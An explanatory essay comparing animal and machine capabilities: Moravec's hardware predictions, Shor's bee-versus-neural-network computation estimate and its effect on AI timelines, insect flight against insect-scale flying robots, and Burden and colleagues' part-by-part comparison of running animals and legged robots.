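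*30 Questions for Hans Moravec* reports that Moravec had been publicly silent for almost two decades when he agreed to an interview in April 2026, which became a profile by Dan Kagan-Kans in New York magazine. Infobae reports that when Kagan-Kans asked whether his 1988 prediction still held, Moravec answered that things were going more or less as expected and wouldn't take much longer. A fuller account, Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), says that the way AI developed surprised him. He had expected engineers to build advanced AI from custom-designed modules and had not taken neural networks seriously, although Geoffrey Hinton was developing them on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon. He also said that his latest robot vacuum cleaner was the first to do what he had hoped for in the 1980s. He had predicted that mouselike robots would have been learning household jobs for six years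 by then.

Moravec had not believed that fast computers were enough. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange about his paper, he wrote that most intuitive intelligence is unconscious and needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations a second. The economist Robin Hanson pressed him on how hardware was supposed to drive progress. If the pace depended on a typical researcher's computer, Hanson asked, would it help to give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire all the rest? Compute matching doesn't answer this well, because it can be used to estimate when a capable program could run but not to explain how anyone would come to have one.

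### Claims of "insect-level" machines

People who learn that a computer is as powerful as an insect's brain may conclude that it also behaves like an insect. In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that laboratory computers were roughly as powerful as ins
 nervous systems, and that the best machines had minds more like those of insects than of people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in the late 1990s that computers in the seventies had power comparable to insects and "achieved approximately insect-level intelligence".

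Even the hardware part of these claims depends on which of Moravec's estimates one uses. The computers available to AI researchers ran at about 1 MIPS from the 1970s until around 1990. His 1988 figure for the brain equals 100 instructions a second per neuron, so 1 MIPS would match 10,000 neurons, as many as one of the smallest insects has in its brain. At his 1998 rate of 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, it would match only 1,000 neurons.

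The comparisons of behaviour were looser. In 2000 Moravec described commercial robots with 10 MIPS as barely insectlike. A shifted bar code or a blocked corridor could confuse them, and he compared this to the way a looped scent trail traps ants and a streetlight traps moths. The robots and insects do fail in similar ways, but an ant that walks in circles on a looped trail can still do many things that a factory delivery robot cannot.

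Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, used such cases as a warning in an online exchange around 2021. Some people then thought newer AI systems had reached the level of insects, and Garfinkel was suspicious because others had thought the same decades earlier. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Bostrom's line was probably a quip and that people often used "insect-level" to mean "pretty dumb". He also thought Bostrom's main point had held up very well, since small computers had limited early AI.

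Garfinkel accepted that Bostrom might have been joking and that Moravec's remarks were brief, but he thought Brooks had meant his comparisons between robots and insects seriously. He warned that people can easily see rough parity with insects if they expect it, rely on impressions, focus mostly on what AI can already do and never specify a test. Christiano accepted much of this. His impression that simulated robots could move roughly as well as insects came from "very fuzzy evaluations", and he knew insect behaviour mainly from online videos and some book chapters. He thought it was fair to group his view with Brooks's.

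The two agreed that a more careful comparison would deserve more trust. Christiano pointed to one that had recently appeared, on vision in bees.

### Bees in a maze

Eleni Shor did that study in 2021, as an intern at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, to check a claim by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there. Cotra had built a model for forecasting AI that assumed a transformative system would need about as much computing power as a human brain. A transformative system is roughly one that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. As evidence for compute matching, Cotra had claimed that computer vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation.

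Shor chose few-shot image classification. In few-shot learning, a system learns a new category or task from a handful of examples. This ability might matter for transformative AI, because a system that learns new tasks efficiently could learn the important ones. Shor admitted that the theoretical case for this choice was not very strong. The practical case was better, since researchers had already tested both bees and neural networks on similar tasks.

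Her evidence about bees came from Zhang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2004), who trained honeybees to fly through a maze with three chambers. On entering, a bee saw a sample picture. From the second chamber it could see four more pictures behind a transparent wall. Each had a tube beside it, and only the tube beside the matching picture led to sugar water. The pictures showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. Over three days of training, each bee earned about 80 rewards for finding exact copies of the sample. The researchers kept moving the correct picture so that the bees could not memorise its position, and a control experiment ruled out smell as a cue.

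In the next task, none of the four pictures was a copy of the sample, and the bees had to pick one of the same kind, such as a different landscape if the sample was a landscape. They chose correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance, although nobody had trained them to sort pictures into kinds.

The bees had also scored about 60 percent when looking for exact copies, which is a much simpler task. Shor suspected that poor eyesight was the main limit. From the layout of the maze, she estimated that the bees saw each picture at an effective resolution of about 20 by 20 pixels, which reduces a landscape to little more than a few blocks of colour. On the other hand, the bees may have learned something during the category test, because they still received rewards and each made about 28 visits. The researchers limited this by testing the bees in bouts of two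 visits, with the original training in between.

Shor compared the bees with a neural network that Lee and colleagues had published in 2019. It sorted 32-by-32-pixel photographs into five categories after seeing one example of each, and it was right 72.8 percent of the time. The bees had chosen among only four pictures, and Shor estimated that their 60 percent accuracy would have been about 55 percent with five. Other networks scored up to about 90 percent, but she picked the weakest on the list because its accuracy was closest to the bees'.

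The scores are only roughly comparable. Two of the bees' four categories were flowers that looked much alike, while the network's categories ranged from aeroplanes to cats. The network had also been trained on many labelled photographs from other categories, and no one knows how much useful knowledge about pictures a bee is born with.

### Estimating a bee's computation

A brain does not perform floating-point operations, so a figure for its FLOP/s needs a definition. Joseph Carlsmith supplied one in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy on the human brain. He estimated the computing power that would be enough to simulate the brain in the detail needed to match its performance at tasks. The method that Shor took from the report adds up two kinds of work:

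brain FLOP/s = (synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal) + (neurons × FLOP/s per neuron)

The first part covers the signals that pass between neurons, and the second covers the computation that determines when each neuron fires. Carlsmith's ranges are wide: 0.1 to 1 signal per second at each synapse, 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, and 100 to 1 million FLOP/s for each neuron's firing computation.

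Shor assumed that bee neurons behave like human ones, which she was very unsure about, and took values near the middle of each range. With a billion synapses and a million neurons, the sums are:

- signals: 10^9 × 0.3 × 10 = 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s
- firing decisions: 10^6 × 10^4 = 10^10 FLOP/s

The total is 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Moravec's rate of 1,000 instructions per second per neuron would give 10^9 instructions per second for the same bee, about a thirteenth of the first figure.

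Shor then estimated how much of this went into one choice. She counted only the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures in the brain that contain about a third of a honeybee's neurons. This gave 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s. The experiment had no record of how long a choice took. Ten-minute tests with about 20 visits allow at most 30 seconds a visit, and she assumed five seconds for the choice, a figure she called somewhat arbitrary. Her estimate for one choice was therefore 4 × 10^9 × 5, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP.

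She estimated the network's figure from a similar one with 18 layers, which needs about 5 × 10^8 FLOP for an image of 112 by 112 pixels. She scaled this down to 12 layers and a smaller image, which gave about 2 × 10^7 FLOP. This adjustment ignores the width of the layers, or the number of features each one computes. If the network that Lee and colleagues used had wider layers, it would need more computation than she estimated, and the gap would be smaller. Shor noted that a direct count from the network's design would probably be more accurate.

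On these figures the bee used a thousand times as much computation as the network and was less accurate.

### How firm the thousandfold gap is

Several of the numbers used to calculate the gap are guesses, and changing them can make the gap much larger or remove it. The table keeps the network at 2 × 10^7 FLOP and varies the assumptions about the bee.

| Assumption about the bee | FLOP per choice | Compared with the network |
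|---|---|---|
| Shor's central estimate (mushroom bodies, 5 seconds) | 2 × 10^10 | 1,000 times |
| The whole brain for 5 seconds | 6.5 × 10^10 | about 3,000 times |
| Mushroom bodies for 0.5 seconds | 2 × 10^9 | 100 times |
| 1% of the mushroom bodies for 0.5 seconds | 2 × 10^7 | equal |
| Central estimate with Carlsmith's lowest values | 3 × 10^8 | about 17 times |
| Central estimate with Carlsmith's highest values | 2 × 10^12 | about 90,000 times |

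The fourth row is plausible. A bee in flight has much else to do, and half a second is a reasonable guess for how long it takes to recognise a picture. In a similar comparison for people, Carlsmith considered that 0.3 to 10 percent of the visual cortex might be used to classify images. If the same shares applied to the mushroom bodies, the bee would use 3 to 100 times as much computation as the network, even with five seconds for each choice.

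Shor's choice of brain region is also doubtful. She took the mushroom bodies to be mostly responsible for both visual processing and learning. They are important for learning and memory, but signals from a bee's eyes go first to the optic lobes behind them, which do most of the early processing of colour, edges and motion. A better count would include the optic lobes and exclude neurons in either region that play no part in the bee's choice. Adding regions can't change the result much, because the whole brain has only about three times the computing power she counted, but excluding uninvolved neurons could change it a great deal.

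The neural network has no similar problem, because all of its operations serve the one task. Better data about bees would not fix this imbalance in the comparison. Shor still thought the result gave some support to compute matching. Carlsmith's brain estimates are normally uncertain by two orders of magnitude, so a gap of three is not enormous, and a much larger one would have cast more doubt on the method.

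This is a weak test, because a method that allows a thousandfold mismatch can fit a wide range of machines, including some much older ones. Christiano suggested that someone in the 1990s could plausibly have made the same comparison and concluded that computer vision had already reached the level of bees, because the comparison is so hard to make and the bees' formal scores are fairly unimpressive.

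### From bees to a forecast

Shor nevertheless worked out what the result would mean for Cotra's model. Carlsmith's range for the human brain is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. If machines need a thousand times less computation than animals for the same task, a transformative system might need only 10^10 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Cotra's central estimate had been 10^16. When Shor put the lower requirement into the model and changed nothing else, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2035. She recommended moving the date only to 2045 because she had so little confidence in the estimate.

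The calculation treats the ratio between bee and network as a general conversion rate between brains and machines, but the ratio depends on the task. Shor gave the example of adding two six-digit numbers. A computer can do this with one floating-point operation, while a person takes a couple of seconds and uses a significant share of a brain that runs at perhaps 10^15 FLOP/s. A conversion rate based on addition would imply that a transformative system needs about 1 FLOP/s, less than a pocket calculator provides. Shor rejected arithmetic as a benchmark because it is irrelevant to the work a transformative system would do and because brains didn't evolve for it. But bees didn't evolve to match photographs in a maze either, so the same doubt applies to her benchmark in a milder form.

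Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the study for a newsletter, objected that it compared a specialist with a generalist. He argued that a network trained only for few-shot classification should be more efficient than an animal that uses the same brain for many other things. Bees use their eyes for tasks such as detecting movement and judging depth, while the network needs only features that help it tell categories apart. He also thought bees would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of image, such as stylised drawings. Another participant in the discussion recalled bees being surprisingly narrow and bad at abstract shapes, but Shor replied that they are quite good at them. In one experiment she cited, bees sorted abstract figures by symmetry with about 85 percent accuracy.

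Shah's last point was that animals' scores measure motivation as well as ability. A bee that lands on the wrong picture may have failed to recognise the right one, or it may have wanted to do something else. It could recognise 90 percent of the pictures and still land correctly only 60 percent of the time.

He guessed that these biases accounted for a factor of about 50, which would reduce the bee's disadvantage from 1,000 to 20. He thought a transformative system would need fairly broad abilities and so would lack the efficiency advantage of a single-purpose classifier, and he suggested that it might need 20 times less computation than a human brain. He thought this would bring the forecast to about 2045, the year Shor had reached by discounting her own result. Both were adjusting the same number by judgement, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

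Shor thought that bees needed fewer examples than image classifiers, which is a separate matter from how much computation each uses. Bees applied what they had learned about finding copies to a task they had not been taught, and other experimenters had trained bees to recognise particular human faces and to tell paintings by Monet from paintings by Picasso. But counting examples can understate how much training bees receive, because they may see only a few different pictures but see each one many times. In the face experiment, they performed reasonably well only after about 30 rounds with the same images. Shor suspected that bees need the repetition more to work out what the task is than to learn the categories, but she was not confident.

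### Moving in order to see

Shor's method treats recognition as something a brain does to a finished image, but a bee helps to make the image because it flies while it looks. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* describes a computer model of this process, which researchers at Sheffield and Queen Mary University of London built and published in 2025. As a bee moves its body, head and eyes, a still pattern becomes a sequence of changing signals. Through repeated exposure, without any reward, the model's neurons gradually became tuned to particular directions and movements. The model then needed only a few active neurons to recognise a pattern.

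The researchers had the model tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign, a task they had earlier given to real bees. The bees had solved it by scanning only the lower half of each sign, and the model did significantly better when it did the same. A partial scan might be enough because the lower half of a plus sign contains a vertical line, while the lower half of a multiplication sign contains two slanting ones. The model could also recognise human faces with a small network of artificial neurons.

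If bees see this way, it affects both quantities Shor had to guess. Scanning a pattern takes longer than recognising it at a glance, which supports a figure of several seconds. Scanning also needs far fewer neurons, which supports a share much smaller than a third of the brain. The second effect could easily be larger. Lars Chittka, one of the researchers, called the minimum number of neurons for such tasks "staggeringly small". But a model shows only that a small circuit could perform them, and a real bee may use more neurons than the minimum.

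The model suggests another reason for the bees' modest scores in the maze. Shor thought the bees made their choice in the second chamber, where they saw the pictures from a distance through a transparent wall. They would have had little chance to inspect details up close, as they can with flowers. A network that receives every image centred and at a fixed size does not have this disadvantage.

The university says the work could lead to robots that need less computing power because they gather information by moving. That is plausible for a machine that has to move anyway. The approach is less useful for a program that sorts stored photographs, because it can't move to get a different view of the scene.

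### Few-shot vision since Shor's study

Shor suspected she had compared the wrong kind of learning. A bee in a maze learns a new task with a brain that evolution has already shaped. She thought this was closer to how GPT-3, a language model from 2020, picks up a task from examples in its input than to how developers train a network from scratch. She suggested comparing bees with models such as OpenAI's CLIP, released in early 2021. CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned images and could sort pictures into new categories using only the category names.

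General models have since taken over this role. By 2026 the leading ones accept images as well as text and can name a flower, a plant stem or a landscape without being given any examples. The bees' test no longer shows much about a machine's ability to learn familiar categories like these from a few examples, because the model saw many flowers in training. Categories with no close counterpart in the training data would be a fairer test.

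These models are generalists too, which removes much of the lopsidedness that Shah objected to, and they reverse Shor's result. A language model uses roughly 2 FLOP per weight to process each token, which is a word, part of a word or a small piece of an image. A model that uses 10 billion weights therefore needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP for one token, which is Shor's estimate for a bee's whole choice. A picture is commonly hundreds of tokens. If Shor had used such a model instead of the small network, the same reasoning would have implied that a transformative system needs hundreds of times more computing power than a human brain, and the forecast would have moved later instead of earlier.

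## Insect flight and insect-sized flying robots

Flight is easier to compare than picture recognition because researchers can measure speed, delay, weight and power in the same units for an insect and a robot. Engineers have also built flying robots not much bigger than a large insect, so the comparison can include the sensors, muscles and energy supply as well as the brain.

### How a fly stays upright

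Flapping flight is naturally unstable. *Active and passive stabilization of body pitch in insect flight* (Ristroph et al., 2013) describes what would happen to a hovering fruit fly that did nothing to correct itself. If something tips the fly forwards, its lift tilts too and pulls it ahead. The wings then meet faster air on the forward sweep than on the backward sweep, so the net drag pushes backwards. Because the wings are above the fly's centre of mass, this drag tips the fly backwards. The fly tips back too far, and the rocking grows until the fly tumbles out of the air.

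To see how real flies avoid this, the researchers glued a tiny magnetic pin to each fly's back and disturbed its flight with a magnetic pulse lasting one wingbeat, about 4 milliseconds. In a typical trial the fly's nose dropped by almost 20 degrees. After 12 milliseconds the fly began to sweep its wings farther forward, which pushed its nose up again, and it had nearly recovered after about 60 milliseconds, or 15 wingbeats. The mean reaction time over 12 trials was 13 milliseconds.

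Vision is probably too slow for this. *Sensory fusion in the hoverfly righting reflex* estimates that a hoverfly needs around 20 milliseconds to process what it sees, yet a falling hoverfly can turn itself upright in 50 milliseconds, or six wingbeats. It can do so even in the dark with its antennae blocked. The fast signal comes from the halteres, a pair of small stalks that evolved from hindwings and work like gyroscopes. *Wings and halteres act as coupled dual oscillators in flies* describes most of the process:

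1. The halteres beat at the same frequency as the wings, and each one swings in a constant plane.
2. When the fly's body rotates, the inertia of the moving haltere resists the change of plane, and this strains the base of the stalk.
3. Sensors around the base register the strain on every stroke.
4. Neurons carry the signal directly to the motor neurons of the flight muscles, which adjust the wings.

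Ristroph and colleagues showed how much flies depend on this loop by gluing the halteres down. The flies still beat their wings normally but tumbled and fell almost straight down. When the researchers also attached about ten dandelion fibres to each fly's abdomen, the flies stayed upright and descended at about 45 degrees. The fibres' drag partly replaced the missing reflex, so how much control an animal needs depends on its body.

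Hsiao, Tagliabue and colleagues (2025) write in *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* that an insect must sense and respond to its own motion at least once per wingbeat to stay stable. That is how often the fly must make corrections, but each correction arrives about three wingbeats after the motion it responds to, because the fly's reaction time is 13 milliseconds.

### Turning, seeing and getting home

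Flies mostly travel in straight lines joined by sudden turns, called saccades. To turn, a fly tilts its body so that some of its lift points sideways. In one species of fruit fly, roll and pitch can change by 45 degrees within 40 milliseconds, or eight wingbeats.

The straight stretches help the fly to see. When it flies forwards, nearby objects move across its eyes faster than distant ones, so the pattern of movement, called optic flow, carries information about distance. Rotation shifts near and far objects equally and blurs the view. Visual signals also drive small muscles that change how the halteres move, which changes the feedback to the wings. Biologists don't fully understand how flies combine their senses. *Neural control and precision of flight muscle activation in Drosophila* describes a continuing debate about which kinds of feedback flight requires.

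A honeybee can forage several kilometres from its hive and fly back in an almost straight line. It keeps a running estimate of where home is by adding up the direction and distance of each part of the trip, a process biologists call path integration. Small errors build up, so as the bee nears the hive it relies increasingly on views it memorised on short learning flights before it started foraging.

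Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, used simulated trips to estimate how much error the remembered views have to correct. They compared the area an insect covers on its outward trips with the area around home where 99 percent of its returns would end if it used path integration alone. The second area was 3.4 percent of the first for honeybees and 7.6 percent for desert ants, or about 18 and 28 percent when measured by radius. Ou and colleagues call the insect error rates they used coarse approximations.

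### A robot with an insect's agility

The most agile insect-sized robot comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It measures 4 centimetres across and weighs 750 milligrams, about as much as seven honeybees. Soft artificial muscles, which change shape when a voltage is applied, beat its four sets of wings 330 times a second, faster than a fruit fly beats its wings.

Hsiao and colleagues built its controller in two stages. They first wrote a program that repeatedly planned a series of commands, allowing for the limits of the muscles and for disturbances such as wind. The program controlled the simulated robot well but needed too much computation to run at the speed the real robot required. They then trained a small neural network to imitate the program. The network had two layers of 128 artificial neurons, computed each command in a few microseconds on an ordinary desktop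 processor, and updated its commands 1,000 times a second.

With this controller, the robot reached 197 centimetres a second, more than five times the previous record for a robot under a gram. Its acceleration peaked at 11.7 metres per second squared, compared with up to 10 for an insect's saccade, and it tilted by as much as 50 degrees. It also completed ten somersaults in 11 seconds, even though its power cable wrapped around its body twice.

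The robot still falls well short of an insect in two respects. At its peak rotation speed of 2,030 degrees a second, it would take about 90 milliseconds to make half a turn, while some insects can flip over in 19. It also cannot turn itself about its vertical axis. When it performs a "saccade", it brakes and flies off in another direction without controlling which way it faces. A fly's saccade does change the way the fly faces, which is a large part of its purpose because the fly has to look where it is going.

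The robot coped well with disturbances. When Hsiao and colleagues exposed it to a wind of 160 centimetres per second, its average position error rose from about 2.9 to 4.6 centimetres. The effect was similar when they deliberately set the conversion from commands to forces 33 percent off.

They also tested how small and how slow the robot's neural network could be. With only 8 neurons in each layer, the robot still flew stably, though its position error more than doubled. All flights succeeded when the network updated more than 200 times a second, but at 50 updates a second the success rate fell by 60 percent. The wings beat 330 times a second, so 200 updates a second is less than one per wingbeat. The rule that Hsiao and colleagues give for insects therefore doesn't strictly apply to their robot's controller, although in these tests the outside cameras still measured the robot's motion about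 400 times a second.

The robot's neural network, with 8 neurons per layer, does only a small part of what a fly's brain does with roughly 140,000 neurons. It follows a path that the researchers worked out beforehand, and one of its inputs is the time since the flight began. It also receives the robot's exact position and speed, which a fly has to work out from its senses. The researchers expect a future robot to store several such networks, one for each kind of manoeuvre, and switch between them.

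Six external cameras made those measurements by tracking reflective markers on the robot's body. A separate computer calculated the commands, and amplifiers sent power through the cable. The robot carried wings and muscles but no sensors, processor or battery.

### Moving the equipment on board

In 2026 the same laboratory moved two of these three things, the sensors and the processor, onto a robot. *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) describes the machine, which weighs 1.29 grams and can fly using both. The smallest aerial robot that could do this before weighed 18 grams.

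The new robot's motion sensor, which combines a gyroscope and an accelerometer, serves a similar purpose to the halteres. A small laser rangefinder measures its height, and a downward-facing optical flow sensor measures how fast the ground passes. A 7-milligram microcontroller combines these readings and calculates the commands 480 times a second. The whole package weighs 244 milligrams.

Using only this equipment, the robot hovered for 10 seconds with an average sideways error of about 2 centimetres, then moved between two points 30 centimetres apart at up to 19.8 centimetres a second, a tenth of the older robot's top speed. The robot estimates its sideways position by adding up its speed over time, so its errors grow, much as they do in an insect's path integration. In a separate demonstration, it flew past obstacles outside the range of the tracking cameras and landed on a sunflower. A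 person steered that flight with a joystick, and the control program ran on an outside computer.

The robot's power supply stayed on the ground. Its muscles need about 2 watts, while its sensors and processor together need 0.12. Hsiao and colleagues estimate that batteries and their electronics would add 1 to 1.5 grams, roughly doubling the robot's weight. At the low end of that estimate, the robot would weigh about 2.3 grams, and its wings can lift only about 2.4. Accurate flight requires lift of at least 1.3 times the robot's weight, so the team thinks a robot carrying its own power would have to be 15 to 35 percent larger. Other groups' robots have flown briefly without a cable, powered by a laser or very bright lamps.

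Other work from 2026 shows that onboard equipment is still the exception. *Model-Reference Adaptive Flight Control of a 95-mg Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Aerial Robot* (2026) describes a robot about the weight of a honeybee that needed six tracking cameras and an external computer and power supply to fly. In August, Hedrick, Gupta and Jayaram wrote in *Towards insect-like distributed proprioception in actuators and appendages* (2026) that robots could manage their most insect-like manoeuvres only with offboard sensors. They gave a 128-milligram robot built-in thin films that measure how its wings sweep and rotate, a little like the strain sensors in an insect's body. A wing sensor of this kind can detect a collision, but the electronics that read the films were still on a separate circuit board.

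### What changes with size

Larger flying machines can carry all of this equipment. *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* (2026) describes a robot that carries its own battery and computer and keeps itself level without outside help. The robot weighs about 20 times as much as the MIT robot with onboard sensors and has a 60-centimetre wingspan.

Energy is a problem for small machines partly because volume shrinks faster than area. A drone of the same shape but half the length has about an eighth of the room for a battery but a quarter of the area for producing lift. *NanoCockpit* (2026) lists a flight time of 7 minutes for a popular 27-gram quadcopter and 13 minutes for one weighing 80 grams.

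Ou and colleagues gave a small drone a honeybee's method of getting home. The drone first makes a learning flight around its starting point, filming in every direction and tracking the way back by path integration. A neural network learns to connect each view with the direction and distance of home. The drone can then fly well outside the learned area, return by path integration, and use the network to correct the remaining error. By the measure used for the insects, the drone's path integration was about as good as a honeybee's. The area around home where nearly all its returns would end was 3.8 percent of its range.

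The smaller network took up 3.4 kilobytes and the larger one 42 kilobytes, while a detailed map of even a modest area usually takes hundreds of megabytes. The drone came within half a metre of home on every indoor and outdoor trip of 30 to 110 metres. On trips of 200 to 600 metres at a large test site, it succeeded 80 percent of the time in light winds and 50 percent in strong winds, with only four or five flights in each condition. The wind tilted its camera, and sun glare spoiled some of its views. The researchers placed objects on the ground because the site had too few nearby landmarks, and they trained the networks for the longer trips on a laptop.

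In 2023 an autonomous racing drone called Swift, built at the University of Zurich, beat three champion drone pilots in head-to-head races using an onboard camera, motion sensor and computer. It had trained in simulation for that particular course and had a map of the gates.

| | Insects | Insect-sized robots | Larger drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | Accelerate at up to 10 m/s²; some flip in 19 ms | 11.7 m/s² with outside tracking; slower flights with sensors and computer on board | Have beaten champion human pilots in races |
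| Endurance | Honeybees forage several kilometres from the hive | 10 to 30 seconds in the 2026 flights with onboard sensors | 7 minutes at 27 grams, 13 at 80 grams |
| Sensing | Eyes, antennae, halteres and strain sensors, all on the body | Outside cameras for the fastest flights; onboard sensors for slower ones | On board |
| Power | Food | Usually a cable | Battery |
| Robustness | A fruit fly recovers from a 20-degree knock in about 60 ms | 4.6 cm average error in a 1.6 m/s wind | The homing drone succeeded on 70% of its longest trips |
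| Range of behaviour | Feeding, mating, escaping and finding the way | Following a set path or a joystick | Usually one task, such as racing or returning home |

### Marshall and Barron's argument

Marshall and Barron (2024), in *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?*, see the honeybee as evidence that robotics has chosen the wrong kind of AI. They compare the bee with the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They estimate that a bee's brain has fewer than half a billion synapses, which is enough for the bee to find its way over several kilometres, choose between flowers, communicate with other bees and help to raise the next generation. It can fly without practice and navigates well after about twenty minutes of flights around the hive. Transformers typically have billions of weights, cost millions of dollars to train, and often need computers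 too large for a robot to carry.

Marshall and Barron attribute the bee's efficiency to the structure of its brain, in which separate regions are specialised for different kinds of information. One network, for example, processes the pattern of polarised light in the sky, which the bee uses as a compass, and passes the result to a circuit that tracks the direction the bee is facing. A transformer starts out with the same repeated blocks whatever its task, so it has to learn regularities like this pattern from data. Marshall and Barron conclude that robotics should borrow more from the design of animal brains. Marshall has a commercial interest in this conclusion, as a founder and shareholder of Opteran, which develops robot software based on insect brains. Barron is an unpaid adviser to the company.

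Weight and power limits rule out large models on small flying robots. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) puts the total power budget of a drone weighing around 30 grams at 7 to 10 watts, of which at most about 0.3 watts can go to sensing and computing. The graphics processors in larger drones can use more than 10 watts on their own. A small drone could send its camera images to a distant computer, but it would then depend on a radio link, which Marshall and Barron count as a drawback.

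The comparison of size is less convincing. Much of a language model's size goes towards knowledge of subjects like law and chemistry, which a bee doesn't need. Marshall and Barron's own figures include an object-recognition network with 10 to 80 million weights, fewer than a bee has synapses. A machine that only has to do what a bee does may need a network no larger than a bee's. The comparison of training time has a similar weakness. Marshall and Barron describe animal brains as having been "pre-trained" by evolution on a planetary scale, and if that counts as training, the bee's took far longer than twenty minutes.

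The homing drone supports one part of their argument, because a network of a few kilobytes can do something useful that engineers usually do with much larger maps, and the plan of combining learning flights with path integration came from bees. It weakens another part, because the network was an ordinary one trained on images, not a copy of a bee's circuits. It also performed better than a design based on the mushroom bodies when Ou and colleagues compared the two.

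MaBouDi, a bee researcher at the University of Sheffield, concludes more broadly that intelligence "does not always require scale". That is true of what bees do, but it doesn't show that a small network could prove theorems or write software.

### Intelligence or hardware

Most of the gap between insects and small robots in staying airborne is in the hardware. The 2026 robot is the strongest evidence because it had to calculate its own position and speed without outside cameras, yet its flight program used only about a quarter of one core of a 7-milligram chip. Wings and muscles account for 81 percent of the robot's weight and 94 percent of its power use, so a better controller would do little to help it carry a battery.

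Body and controller are harder to separate at this size than in most robots. Pérez-Arancibia (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence for Advanced Bioinspired Microrobotics*, argues that engineers should build control into the body because batteries, computers and sensors are hard to shrink. The wings of his laboratory's 95-milligram flying robot rotate to a useful angle as the air pushes against a flexible hinge, so no motor or program has to turn them. The dandelion fibres did something similar for the flies without halteres. A fly may therefore need only a small flight controller partly because its body does some of the controlling, which engineers would miss if they copied only the controller.

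Fast flight is a harder case because no insect-sized robot has yet combined the agility of the 2025 machine with the onboard sensors of the 2026 one. Hsiao and colleagues found that the 2026 robot estimated its position less accurately when it tilted quickly. Better sensors might fix this, or a better way of combining sensor readings, which flies seem to have. The remaining gap therefore can't be attributed entirely to muscles and batteries.

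Even drones with room for a good camera and computer behave much less like bees than they would if weight were the only obstacle to matching an insect's range of behaviour. The homing drone, for example, carries a general-purpose computer, but it can return to only one place and can't yet recognise its landing spot or land on it precisely. Engineers usually build a drone to do one job, so these limits don't prove that they couldn't build one with a bee's full repertoire. But nobody has shown that they can, and the success of an 8-neuron flight controller is no evidence that a bee's other behaviours would be equally easy to reproduce.

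Steering a fly-sized robot requires far fewer decisions per second than keeping it upright. Based on the sunflower flights, Hsiao and colleagues estimate that a program replacing the person with the joystick would have to make only one or two decisions a second, and they think it could run on the robot's existing chip. In drone tests by Park and colleagues, the fastest of the leading commercial models took 1.4 seconds per decision, which is far too slow to balance such a robot but nearly fast enough to steer it. The model would still have to run on a computer elsewhere.

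## Running animals and running robots, compared part by part

Legged robots the size of dogs and people have room for much better hardware than insect-sized flying robots, but in 2024 they still ran worse than animals. In *Why animals can outrun robots*, Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) asked whether animals run better because they have better parts. They found that, with few exceptions, the engineered parts matched or beat the biological ones.

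### Judging the whole runner

Burden and colleagues defined "running" as any movement on legs that touch the ground intermittently. They judged runners on range, agility and robustness. Range is how far a runner can go on its own. Agility covers speed, jumping and turning. Robustness is how well a runner keeps its range and agility when its body or surroundings change.

The robot Ranger held the record for range on one battery charge. It walked 65 kilometres in 31 hours and used half as much energy as a walking person of the same weight. But it walked on a smooth track, and a small rock could have made it fall. Animals were faster than robots at every size. The fastest robots came close on regular ground, but the gap grew on loose or uneven ground. The difference in robustness was even larger. Rhinoceros beetles can carry 30 times their own weight without tiring, and many lizards and insects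 can shed a limb and keep running. A heavy load or a damaged leg sharply reduces a robot's speed and range.

These judgements are fairly coarse. In *Why can animals outrun robots?*, a commentary on the review, Burden explained that the team had first planned to score many animals and robots on a fixed set of measures. They dropped the plan partly because existing measures of agility and robustness are inadequate, and partly to avoid embarrassing colleagues whose robots scored badly. Few people would have disputed the overall verdict in 2024, but without scores it is hard to tell how much of the gap later robots have closed.

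### Comparing the parts

Comparing individual parts is much more exact. Burden and colleagues divided a runner into power supply, frame, actuators (the muscles or motors that move it), sensors and control. The table gives the main values from the supplement to their review. Strain is the fraction by which something stretches, and torque is turning force.

| System | Measure | Animals | Machines | Who leads |
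|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Energy stored (kWh/kg) | 6.7 (fat) | 2.7 (petrol), 0.2 (battery) | Animals |
| Power | Power delivered (kW/kg) | 1.2 | 0.2 (petrol), 10.9 (battery) | Machines |
| Power | Refuelling rate (kW/kg) | 0.8 | 28,500 (petrol), 0.2 (battery) | Machines |
| Frame | Stiffness relative to density (MPa·m³/kg) | Under 10 (bone, insect cuticle) | 71 (carbon fibre) | Machines |
| Frame | Strength relative to density (kPa·m³/kg) | Under 90 | 516 (carbon fibre) | Machines |
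| Actuators | Peak torque (Nm/kg) | 6 to 133 | 14 to 164 | About even |
| Actuators | Power (W/kg) | 50 to 350 | 1,000 to 10,000 | Machines |
| Sensors | Faintest detectable light | 1 photon | 1 photon | Even |
| Sensors | Smallest detectable strain | 10^-5 to 10^-3 | 10^-11 to 10^-8 | Machines |
| Sensors | Number of strain sensors | 100 to 10,000 | About 10 | Animals |
| Control | Signal delay along a one-metre leg | 8.3 ms | 0.0013 ms | Machines |
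| Control | Number of neurons, real or artificial | 10^6 to 8.6 × 10^10 | 10^4 to 10^6 | Animals |

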